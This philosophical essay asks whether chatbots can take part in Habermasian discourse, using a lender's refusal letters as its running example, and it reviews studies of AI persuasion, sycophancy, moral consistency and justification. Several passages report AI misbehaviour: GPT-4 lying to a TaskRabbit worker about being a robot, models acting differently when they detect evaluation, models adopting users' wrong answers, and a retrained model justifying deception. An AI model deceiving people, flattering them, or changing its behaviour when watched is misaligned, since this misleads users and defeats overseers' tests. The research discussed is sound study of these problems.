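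Habermas's main contrast is between *communicative action*, in which people try to reach an understanding that each accepts because of the reasons for it, and *strategic action*, in which someone tries to influence others to get a result. An officer who threatens to report the applicant to a credit agency unless she drops her appeal acts strategically, and she can tell. He also acts strategically if he pretends to weigh her arguments while following a script for ending complaints, but this is harder to notice because the script works only if she believes he is listening. Habermas thought strategic speech depends on communicative speech in this way. Most commentators think he failed to prove this dependence as a general thesis about action, but many keep the distinction.

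Habermas's own theory could be read as excusing the lender from fair discussion, because he described the economy as a sphere that money coordinates without much need for agreement. Hans Joas replied that every sphere of life contains many kinds of action. Whichever of them is right, a lender that invites appeals has invited people to argue against its decisions.

### Alexy's rules

Habermas borrowed his rules of discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, and offered them as a sample rather than a complete list:

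1. Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may stop anyone from using these rights.

Participants must also say only what they believe, and must justify what they say on request or give reasons for declining to.

Habermas finds such rules by looking for statements that undermine themselves. "It is raining but I don't believe it" could be true, but nobody can sincerely assert it, which suggests that asserting something involves presenting oneself as believing it. No real discussion follows all the rules, but according to Habermas, people who argue have to assume that the rules roughly hold. Otherwise they would have no reason to treat the outcome as more than a victory for one side.

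### Thinking alone and answering to others

Kant asked each person to test a rule of conduct by considering whether everyone could follow it. A conscientious director of the lender could do this alone. She might ask whether she would accept being refused a loan after one missed payment, and decide that she would.

Habermas objects that Kant assumed people can imagine themselves in everyone else's situation. That may work where lives are much alike. But a director who is paid on the same day every month may never realise that a freelance translator's income depends on when clients pay, though the translator could tell her. In *Morality and Ethical Life* (1988), Habermas therefore replaces the private exercise with a public one, in which each person keeps the right to say yes or no. In *Once again* (2021), he describes this as moving practical reason from the solitary mind into a discussion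 among the people affected.

Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse. Under a further principle, they would have to accept the foreseeable effects that everyone's following the norm would have on each person's interests and values.

Other people may know things that the director does not, but Habermas also gives a deeper reason for asking them. He thinks that when people agree to a norm after a fair discussion, their agreement helps to make the norm valid. Astronomers' agreement about the age of a star, by contrast, is at most a sign that they are right. On this view, the director could correctly guess what borrowers would say and still lack their actual agreement. But the word "could" in the principle leaves some room for working out the answer without holding the discussion.

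Henselmans and colleagues point out that the moral dilemmas they put to language models are solitary. The models justify a verdict to nobody in particular, and no affected person is there to object.

### How a chatbot fares under the rules

It is unclear whether the rule of admission covers chatbots. A language model can produce speech, and with the right software it can act on a file. But Buddeberg reports that most philosophers think it lacks the freedom and the ability to act for reasons that responsibility requires. If they are right, the rule does not cover it, and leaving it out of a discussion wrongs nobody, though leaving out the applicant would wrong her. A person can still bring a good point the model has made into the discussion.

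A chatbot can easily follow the rule about questioning and asserting by asking for evidence and raising considerations that nobody has mentioned, but it may still prevent the applicant from doing the same. Suppose the lender has instructed it not to discuss the limit of 30, and it answers every question about the limit by offering to help with something else. The lender has then taken away her right to question any assertion she chooses.

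The right to express needs and feelings exists to protect people who have them. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes that different kinds of utterance have different standards. A promise is good if the speaker keeps it, so the lender can make its chatbot's promises good by keeping them. Judging a chatbot's expressions of feeling would apparently require crediting it with a mind first, and the paper cautions against language models that produce such expressions, with some exceptions. When a chatbot says "I understand your perspective", it may be neither right nor wrong.

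Coercion is harder to assess. Nobody can frighten a chatbot with dismissal, but its developer trained it and the lender wrote its instructions, and either can change what it will say tomorrow. One could call this an extreme form of coercion, or reply that parents and schools also shape people without making their arguments worthless. But a person can come to criticise her upbringing and act on that criticism, whereas a developer could retrain a model that did the same. For the applicant, it matters more whether an argument can change the result. If the chatbot can't reopen her case and doesn't pass her argument to anyone who can, even her best argument will achieve nothing, whether or not the chatbot concedes it.

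### Whether a machine can mean what it says

Habermas requires participants to mean what they say. If that requires believing what they say, a chatbot can be sincere only if it has beliefs, and whether chatbots have beliefs is disputed. A more modest test would be whether what a system tells its listener matches the information and aims that guide the rest of its behavior.

Those who think that machines can be sincere or insincere in this modest sense can point to a safety test of GPT-4 discussed in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The model needed a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and the worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. Testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. According to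 the paper, the case illustrates "a limited sense" in which a model has something like communicative intentions. If the excuse was a lie, then it also makes sense to say of the model, on other occasions, that it is not lying.

A sceptic can reply that the written reasoning was more text from the same source, written at the testers' request. On this view, sincerity concerns a speaker's inner world, so a system without one can't tell the truth or lie about it. *Asymmetric Communication* offers a way to hold this view while accepting that people communicate with chatbots. Following the sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Elena Esposito, it argues that communication succeeds when the receiver makes sense of a message, so a machine can take part without understanding or intending anything.

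Training makes both answers harder to defend. Developers adjust models towards responses that people prefer, and people like to feel understood. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, compared human and machine replies that had changed someone's mind, using conversations from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their opinions. They examined the social functions of sentences, such as conveying knowledge, building trust or signalling similarity. Training on human preferences led the models to mirror the human pattern, which may make people easier to influence. People who write "I felt the same way once" have usually felt something, but a model may write it because similar sentences did well in training.

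People learn tact in a similar way, and nobody thinks a nurse is insincere because she was taught to sound kind, though her later behaviour may show that she is. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas held that speakers cannot prove their sincerity by argument and can only show it in how they behave afterwards. The evidence on how consistently models behave gives cause for concern. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models change how they communicate when the setting suggests that an institution is evaluating them, and concludes that they adapt strategically. That conclusion may be too strong, since people also speak more carefully in front of an examiner without changing what they think. A change in the reasons a model gives, or in its decision, matters more than a change in its tone.

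The applicant does not need to settle this dispute. If the lender knows it refused her because of her street and lets the chatbot cite the missed payment instead, the lender has deceived her, whether or not a chatbot can deceive anyone.

### A machine as mediator

A machine can also help people argue with one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared views, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system presented the drafts predicted to have the most support. The members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

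The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views also tended to move closer together. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the comparison does not show that the machine would outperform a skilled mediator.

The system met one of Habermas's conditions, because people supplied the opinions and kept the right to reject the result, but it fell short of what he had in mind in other ways. The participants wrote to the machine and never had to answer one another. The system also chose statements by how much support they were likely to win, and people may endorse a statement because its wording offends nobody. A group can then agree on a text without dealing with anyone's objection.

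### Machines that argue to win

Other researchers have given models a side to argue. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details about the participant they were debating, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had those details, it was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64 per cent of the cases where the two differed. Without them, it was about as persuasive as the human opponents.

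Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which almost 77,000 people talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Personal details mattered less here. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and a well-chosen instruction made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In 2026 researchers in the same programme reported that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Henselmans and colleagues note that the experts were prepared and had incentives to win, and worry that such skill in AI systems could make bad justifications harder to spot.

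Not all of this is manipulation. A good argument should persuade people, and a chatbot that convinces the applicant by showing her accurate repayment figures has treated her well. Personal details can also serve honest argument, since an explanation that addresses a freelancer's circumstances is more useful than a general one. A flood of facts also looks more like reasoning than a threat or an appeal to vanity does.

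The findings on accuracy count against legitimacy. A listener who hears twenty factual claims in a few minutes cannot check them, so she has to trust that the speaker could back up each one. If the methods that persuade her also produce more false claims, she is being moved by reasons that would fail if she checked them. Success in persuasion is therefore poor evidence that a machine's justifications are good, and a lender that judged its chatbot by how many applicants dropped their appeals would be rewarding persuasiveness rather than good justification. The exchange is also lopsided, because the chatbot may change the applicant's mind, but she cannot change the lender's unless someone passes on what she said.

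### What the developers ask of their models

The companies that build these systems have written rules about this. Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind | By default the assistant should not mislead users, whether by false statements or by leaving out something important |
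| Influence | Only legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument; appeals to emotion must be accurate and relevant | The assistant should not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis |
| Persuasive writing on request | Allowed, because a requested essay is not a sincere assertion | Allowed for general political audiences, but not to manipulate particular people or groups |

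Both sets of rules come close to Habermas's contrast between giving reasons and acting on someone. Anthropic usefully adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The loan officer with a hidden script would fail this test.

The exception for requested writing leaves a gap, because a user who asks for a one-sided essay knows what she is getting, but a later reader may not. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so Anthropic deals with such cases under its rules on avoiding harm. A model could therefore follow every honesty rule and still help produce the kind of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

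These documents state what the companies intend, but training does not guarantee that a model will follow them. By Habermas's standard, the documents also need to be justified, because they affect many people who had no part in agreeing to them.

### Simulating the people affected

Nobody can bring together everyone affected each time an AI system makes a decision. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the system should estimate what those people would agree to, and spend more effort on the estimate when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. The proposal draws on *contractualism*, a family of theories that justify rules by the agreements people would make under fair conditions.

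One version of the ideal multiplies together each person's gain from an arrangement. If two neighbours gain 5 each, the product is 25. If one gains 9 and the other 1, the total is still 10 but the product is only 9, so the method favours arrangements that benefit both. Working this out takes time and information, so the machine chooses between methods that need less of both. It can follow a rule, predict what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation. It should use a more demanding method only when the expected improvement justifies the extra time and information.

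Levine and colleagues tested two of these methods on 240 cases in which an AI agent might have to break a rule, such as opening a colleague's protected file when nobody can reach him. Models told to follow rules did well on easy cases and badly on hard ones, where breaking the rule would benefit everybody involved. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most text. Those told to choose a method first came in between. The researchers scored the models against answers they had written themselves, without asking anyone in the colleague's position whether he minded.

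Habermas would also object to the kind of agreement Levine and colleagues describe, a contract that self-interested people accept because each does better with it than without it. He explicitly distinguishes such a bargain from an agreement that people reach because the same reasons convince them. An applicant desperate for money might accept terms she thinks unjust, and a simulation that correctly predicted her acceptance would not show that the terms were fair.

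Evidence also suggests that models are poor stand-ins for a varied group of people. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reviews 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents justified their views and treated each other respectfully, scoring about as well as people on such measures. To test whether they had also reasoned together, he used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies.

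Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks some policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the gap between the two. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap. If every pair correlates at 0.8 on considerations and 0.7 on policies, the gap is 0.1 and the group scores 0.8. If the policy correlation is only 0.2, the group scores −0.2, because people who see the issue alike want different policies for no visible reason. Two people who disagree about everything can still score well if their different policy preferences follow from their different concerns.

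The agents' scores rose only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. The agents began with about a third of the variety of opinion found in human assemblies. Their views then spread out, whereas people's views usually converge in such discussions. Some of this divergence may reflect how close together the agents started. Giving them different personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

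Flechtner concludes that models can support human deliberation but should not replace it. His results are stronger evidence against using a panel of models to settle a disputed moral question than against simulating a narrow conflict over a file, where the interests are few and fairly obvious. The results also concern current models, and a later system might represent people's views much better.

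Better simulation would not remove Habermas's deeper objection, since a person who is only simulated cannot complain that the simulation got her wrong. Supporters of simulation largely accept that real discussion is better. Levine and colleagues rank actual negotiation closest to their ideal. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) models a hypothetical negotiation in formal logic and says that letting agents challenge and revise positions over several turns would bring the model closer to the contractualist ideal.

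There is still disagreement about when a machine should stop estimating people's objections and ask them directly. A lender could sensibly use a model to predict the objections that applicants might raise. If the model predicted that some missed payments were the bank's fault, the lender could add a question about this to its form. The applicant could then explain what happened, and someone at the lender would still have to read her answer.

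## Whether language models stand by their reasons when questioned

Brandom and Habermas both hold that someone who gives a reason takes on a duty to defend or withdraw it. A chatbot can easily tell the applicant why the lender refused her, but someone has to argue with it to find out whether it stands by those reasons. In 2026, several research groups tested language models this way on a large scale.

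### When to hold firm and when to give way

Someone can stand by a reason and still be willing to give it up. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe explained why in their book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), whose argument Krabbe (1999) summarised in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*. When one person defends a claim and another doubts it, the dispute can end only if one of them changes position. Someone who never retracts anything, however good the arguments against her, therefore makes discussion pointless, and so does someone who retracts all the time. If a loan officer grants that the applicant's bank was at fault, then takes it back once the applicant has built her case on it, the applicant cannot make any progress.

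Krabbe separates assertions from concessions. A speaker has to defend an assertion if someone challenges it, whereas a concession only lets the other side use the point. A chatbot that accepts for the sake of argument that a bank was at fault doesn't have to prove that claim, but it shouldn't deny the claim two messages later.

Retracting a reason can also mean giving up the assumptions that supported it. In Krabbe's example, Peter says that the good skating weather will last, because John told him that the almanac predicts it. When Olga asks what good the almanac is, Peter drops it and cites the weather reports instead. He can keep his claim about the weather, but he has given up the whole argument from the almanac, including the assumption that John is reliable.

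### Choosing the questions

In *Arguing Forever?*, Govier (1997) discusses the logician Ralph Johnson's proposal that a complete argument must reply to objections and to rival positions. She agrees that replies matter, because an argument can meet her own three criteria and still have a false conclusion. Premises that are reasonable to believe may turn out to be false, and good grounds may fall short of proof. But nobody can answer every possible objection, so she thinks people have to pick out the ones that deserve a reply.

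Walton's *argumentation schemes* offer a way to pick which questions to ask. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning, such as arguing from an expert's opinion, from an analogy or from consequences. Each scheme has its own *critical questions* about the ways that kind of argument tends to fail. Someone who cites an expert can expect people to ask whether the expert knows this particular subject, and someone who uses an analogy can expect questions about how the two cases differ. A speaker's choice of argument therefore determines which questions she ought to be able to answer.

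In September 2026, Henselmans and colleagues turned this into a test for language models, scored by Govier's criteria. Sufficient grounds is the hardest of the three criteria to meet, because premises can be acceptable and relevant but still too weak to support the conclusion.

### One dilemma in four phases

In an invented dilemma, a loan officer notices that an applicant has left a small debt off her form. The rules require him to report it, and the lender will then refuse her. She needs the money to move away from a violent partner. The test would go as follows:

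1. The model reasons about the case and gives a verdict with a justification. Suppose it concludes that the officer should keep quiet, because her safety matters more than a small omission and the loan will get her away.
2. A second model, acting as judge, identifies the scheme. Here it is *value-based practical reasoning*, which recommends an action because it serves a goal that some value supports. The judge then fits the scheme's critical questions to the case. Could the officer get her to safety in another way? Does honesty towards the lender matter more?
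3. The first model answers the questions. To the first one, it might reply that a refuge could perhaps take her in and that the officer may want to look into this.
4. Two judge models mark each answer from 1 to 3 for acceptability, relevance and grounds, and then mark the defence as a whole. The reply about the refuge is believable and relevant, but it leaves unclear whether the officer should still keep quiet, so a judge might give it 1 for grounds.

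A defence fails if it gets a mark of 1 on any of these criteria. The judges also mark *commitment stability*, which does not count towards failure. A model gets the top mark for holding its position, the middle mark for weakening it, and the lowest for contradicting or abandoning it. The reply about the refuge would probably get the middle mark.

### How nine models defended themselves

Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer. They tested the reasoning each model wrote before its verdict separately from the justification it gave afterwards. This produced 6,778 scored defences, counting each judge's score separately. The judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest. Overall, 18.2 per cent of defences failed.

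| Model | Defences that failed | Commitment stability (0 to 1) | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (justification only) | 1.0% | 0.90 | Not measured |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
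| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |

Claude and Llama produced about two thirds of all the failures. The models failed mainly because their answers gave too little support to the conclusion. They seldom made unreasonable claims and almost never gave irrelevant answers. Only 2.1 per cent of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Much more often, a model kept its verdict but qualified it. Claude, the least stable model, weakened its position in 75 per cent of its defences but contradicted or abandoned it in only 9.3 per cent.

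Henselmans and colleagues count this as evidence against the strongest form of the facsimile problem, according to which a model that only imitates moral reasoning should be unable to defend its steps when someone questions them. That seems right, though a model could also have learned from its training data how people usually answer such questions.

Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested. Claude came last, and GPT-5.4 rated Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude itself did, so simple favouritism doesn't explain the ranking. But the judges disagreed on 29 per cent of Claude's defences and 30 per cent of Llama's, so the results are least certain for the two models that did worst. Llama also often ignored the required format, and in those cases the judges were partly marking the formatting. Comparing the two judges would not reveal any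 bias they shared, such as a preference for confident prose.

It is also hard to say whether a failure rate of 18.2 per cent is bad, because nobody put the same questions to people. Govier describes interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and reoffending. Half could not state any objection to their own view.

### The reasoning and the final justification

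In the eight models whose reasoning the judges could read, that reasoning was slightly easier to defend than the polished justification that followed it, by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning spells out trade-offs that a model leaves out when it writes for a reader.

The design may also have made the models' reasoning easier to defend than their justifications. Most models cannot see their earlier reasoning later in a conversation, so the researchers showed it to them again before questioning them about it. A model therefore had two texts to draw on when defending its reasoning, but only one when defending its justification. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers had only the companies' summaries of the reasoning, and GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted.

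The reasoning and the justification used the same scheme in 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications. In the invented dilemma, a model might weigh safety against honesty in its reasoning but justify its answer only by predicting that a refusal would leave the woman in danger. A reader who disputed that prediction would be challenging an argument that played a smaller part in the reasoning. Some of the mismatches may be classification errors, because a single model classified all the schemes and "her safety matters most" is close in meaning to "otherwise she will come to harm".

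### Evasion or proper concession

Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds but contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps" (roughly 13 per thousand words, compared with 9). Henselmans and colleagues interpret this as the evasion Walton and Krabbe warned about, in which a speaker retreats from a commitment whenever it becomes difficult.

Their evidence doesn't establish this. They also searched for explicit concessions such as "you're right" and found none in 96.7 per cent of defences, and they leave open in their appendix whether the hedging was warranted. Counting words cannot settle that question. In the invented dilemma, a model could write that the officer might keep quiet but that others could perhaps see it differently, or that he should report the debt if a refuge might take her in tonight. Both answers contain "might", but only the second includes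 a condition that would change the verdict, and it is probably the better answer.

Krabbe's point about the consequences of retraction suggests a better test. When a model qualifies a premise, researchers could check whether it also qualifies everything that depended on that premise. Muhammad ran this test by hand in the conversation about AI companions, and the model did not fully pass.

The study also had no affected person in the exchange. Govier, quoted in Allen (2013), says a premise is acceptable if the person to whom the argument is addressed could reasonably accept it. The officer's applicant might know that the refuge is full, or she might prefer to declare the debt and accept the risk. A model that changed its advice after learning this would be right to concede, but in a test without her, the same change lowers its stability score. Henselmans and colleagues recognise the problem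 and call for tests in which a system has a defined role and someone present can accept or reject its concessions.

### Changing the reasons from outside

A model may also defend a position well because someone trained it to argue that way. This effect can be large. In the samples that Nguyen and colleagues read for their August 2026 study, a version of Llama trained on inverted rules about fairness justified itself by self-interest in 17 of 20 cases. When the researchers added an instruction that stressed honesty and fairness, all 20 of its justifications appealed to moral principle. When they gave the original Llama an opposite instruction, it gave self-interested reasons in 17 of 20 cases.

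In one dilemma, the model had to decide whether to reveal that an employee called Dave was mining cryptocurrency at work. The original model told the truth because honesty is the best policy. The version with inverted rules chose to say that Dave was running a simulation, citing his privacy and the risk to his reputation. (The researchers' category of self-interest is broad enough to include protecting someone else's reputation.)

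In a larger test, 63 per cent of the altered model's answers violated the reference norm while the rule it stated still matched the action it chose. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a coherent defence of a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one. Coherence under questioning is therefore no sign that a model's reasons are good, and anyone who can edit the instructions may be able to replace those reasons without offering an argument. But the effect varied between models. Qwen still gave mostly moral reasons after the same training, and Pixtral's answers were often incoherent. All three models were small, and the 100 dilemmas came from only two basic stories.

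### Giving way to pressure

Critical questions ask a model to support its answer, but users often insist on a different one. Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean a model's tendency to adopt whatever view the user states. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models by asking a question and then pushing three times for a particular answer. When the question had a known answer, they pushed for a wrong one.

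| What the user pressed | How often the models ended up adopting it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a simple factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes several clues to refute | 29.7% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

In the puzzles, a user might insist that the Dane owns the dog, and the model needs anywhere from one to 16 clues to rule this out. The harder the claim was to check, the more often models accepted it. Repeating the claim worked about as well as appealing to authority or emotion, and most models that gave in did so the first time the user pressed them.

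Yang and colleagues then separated the puzzles a model could solve from those it could not. Among the harder puzzles, models gave up their answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, but adopted the user's answer in 35.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could not solve. By Brandom's standard, a model that cannot support its answer ought to withdraw it. The models' mistake was to assert the user's answer with no better support. With their reasoning settings at maximum, two of the models solved nearly all the puzzles and never gave in to the user.

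More reasoning helps less when a question has no answer that can be checked. It reduced Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of personal choices from 44 to 25 per cent but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90 per cent. On disputed policies, endorsement rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Grok 4.3 to 51.4 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An applicant who asks a chatbot whether the lender treated her fairly is asking this kind of question, so she may learn little from its agreement.

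An argument can change a model's answer even when a user's insistence does not. In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had seven models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them a coherent argument for a wrong option, without any pressure from a user. The models gave up between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of their correct answers. The highest figure came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and all the models had their reasoning modes switched off. A reasonable speaker should be able to change their mind after hearing an argument, but a model that drops nearly every correct answer is not distinguishing good arguments from bad ones.

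A challenge that offers no argument or evidence, such as "Are you sure?", should make little difference to a model's answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges make models abandon correct answers but do not lead them to fix wrong ones. A person who asks a chatbot this question may therefore end up with a worse answer than the first.

### Deciding like cases differently

A speaker who gives a reason in one case commits to treating similar cases the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this, using 2,939 disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had another model rewrite each story while keeping the conflict the same, then asked four models who was at fault.

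Trivial changes to a story, such as a different day's weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as one would expect from asking the same model twice. Changing the narrative point of view altered 24.3 per cent. A lender's chatbot might reach one verdict on an applicant's own letter and another on a clerk's summary of it. Some of the altered verdicts differed only slightly, because a shift from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is at fault" counts as a change even though both clear the narrator. The rewritten stories also dropped the forum's vocabulary, which may have affected how the models read them.

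The arrangement of the instructions seemed to matter even more. When the researchers varied, for example, whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, the verdicts from structured versions agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. The sample for this test gave extra weight to disputes in which nobody was clearly at fault, where verdicts are least stable, so the figure may exaggerate the problem. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

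Developers can train a model to be more consistent, but its judgement may not improve. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments that it judged to be better. Afterwards it used "must" and "should" more often. On hard cases, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3 per cent. But when it was given each side of a quarrel separately, it still agreed with whoever was speaking in 44 per cent of cases, almost as often as before. It also became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables. A lender that tested its chatbot only for consistency could mistake the effects of such training for better judgement.

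### What a model treats as its own view

Commitment requires more than a steady answer, because the speaker must be answering for something she actually said. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sycophancy* by recording each model's view of a moral dilemma on a scale from 1 to 7, then presenting the dilemma again with a note that misstated the model's earlier answer.

GPT-4o came to favour the planted view in about 90 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the researchers attributed the same view to another AI. Much of the effect depended on the word "your". Newer models adopted the planted view less often, in 12 to 42 per cent of trials. The researchers then argued for each model's original view. Depending on the model, models kept between 26 and 86 per cent of the adopted views, so they often continued to favour positions they had not originally held. But the researchers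 repeated the planted view along with the counterargument, and where the note had called it the model's own answer, they repeated that claim too.

A sceptic can reasonably take this as evidence that the model is continuing a text rather than keeping its word. People can also be wrong about what they said, but they can usually consult their memory or someone who was there, whereas the models in this experiment had only the note. Still, a new clerk who takes over the applicant's file is in much the same position. He defends what the file records, although he never said it, and the lender is still bound by it because it has to honour what its staff wrote and can check that the file is genuine.

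These experiments can therefore show whether a model responds well when its reasons are challenged, and the best models often do when they can check the claims and have room to reason. The experiments cannot show that a model has a duty to defend its reasons, since a system could pass every test without having one. They also don't track what happens after the conversation, and a concession from the chatbot does little for the applicant unless the lender honours it.

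## Whether a justification must state the reason that produced the decision

A chatbot may defend its reasons well under questioning even when the lender refused the applicant for a different reason. Her missed payment can be a *good reason* for the refusal without being the *operative reason*, the one that produced it. The loan officer who was helping her own brother gave a good reason and hid the operative one.

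People who think institutions owe reasons disagree about whether a justification must state the reason that produced the decision. Babic and colleagues can accept a justification that people work out after an opaque model has decided, whereas Baum, Mantel and colleagues want to know what the system weighed.

### Why the cause might not matter

A mathematician may find a proof in a dream. Anyone can check the proof by going through its steps, and if they hold, it doesn't matter that the proof came from a dream. American appeal courts similarly uphold a lower court's judgment if the result is right, even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it, because sending the case back would only produce the same result. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* adds that the US Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated.

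Some reasons are enough by themselves to justify refusing a loan, just as a valid proof is enough to establish its conclusion. Suppose the law forbids lending to anyone under eighteen and the applicant is seventeen. The model rejected her application because of her postcode, but the refusal letter cites her age. The letter is an unfaithful explanation of the model's decision, but an accurate one could not have got her the loan.

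A missed payment is different, because it counts against lending without ruling it out, so somebody has to decide how much it should count. An applicant who reads that the lender refused her for a missed payment has to trust that the lender gave it enough weight to lead to the refusal.

### What American judges require of officials

Government agencies also make decisions that the facts do not settle, so American judges have had to consider whether an agency can defend a decision with a reason it did not rely on at the time. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

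While the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was reviewing plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission accepted that they had acted honestly and paid a fair price. But it approved the reorganisation only if they surrendered the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest, while other shareholders could exchange theirs for stock in the new company. It believed it was applying a rule against such trading that the courts had already established.

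The courts had not set any such rule. The Commission then offered the Supreme Court a better argument, that managers have so much control over a reorganisation that a strict rule is justified. The Court accepted that the Commission had broad powers to protect investors, but refused to uphold the order on this ground because the Commission had not relied on it when it acted. Congress had given the Commission the job of judging what was fair to investors, and if the judges had upheld the order for a policy reason the Commission had never adopted, they would have been doing that job themselves.

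Justice Black objected that the Court was merely asking the Commission to use more words. He had a point, since the Commission refused the managers again and the Court upheld the refusal in 1947, in an opinion by Justice Murphy. But this time the Commission had to defend the policy as its own.

*Chenery* stops an agency from changing its grounds after it has made a decision, but it does not require anyone to find out what the officials were thinking. Even if a commissioner had secretly disliked the managers, the agency could have won if he had written a sound opinion at the time.

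The Court applied the same principle to a missing reason in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal road safety agency had cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Manufacturers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and the agency expected many people to detach them permanently. Justice White, writing for the Court, pointed out that this was at most a reason to stop accepting detachable belts, and that the agency had not discussed requiring airbags alone, even though it still considered them effective.

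The industry's lawyers gave reasons against doing so, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. White replied that courts may not accept "post hoc rationalizations" from lawyers, and that judges may not supply the missing reasons themselves. A court can uphold a badly worded decision if it can reasonably follow the agency's thinking, but this decision contained no reasoning about airbags. The case went back to the agency, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation later adopted a standard requiring automatic protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in. The people who challenged the decision eventually got a different result, unlike the managers in *Chenery*.

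Unlike the previous two cases, *Department of Commerce v. New York* raised the problem of an official giving a false reason at the time of the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court (2019) considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found his decision reasonable on the evidence before him but still ruled against him, so having a good reason was not enough.

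But the government's own files showed that the Secretary had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director, who did not know why he wanted it, saw his own task as finding "the best rationale". Staff tried and failed to get a request from either the Department of Homeland Security or an immigration office. The Secretary then contacted the Attorney General himself, and Commerce staff helped to draft the Justice Department's request. The Court concluded that the only reason the Secretary had given seemed contrived, and sent the decision back. The census went ahead without the question.

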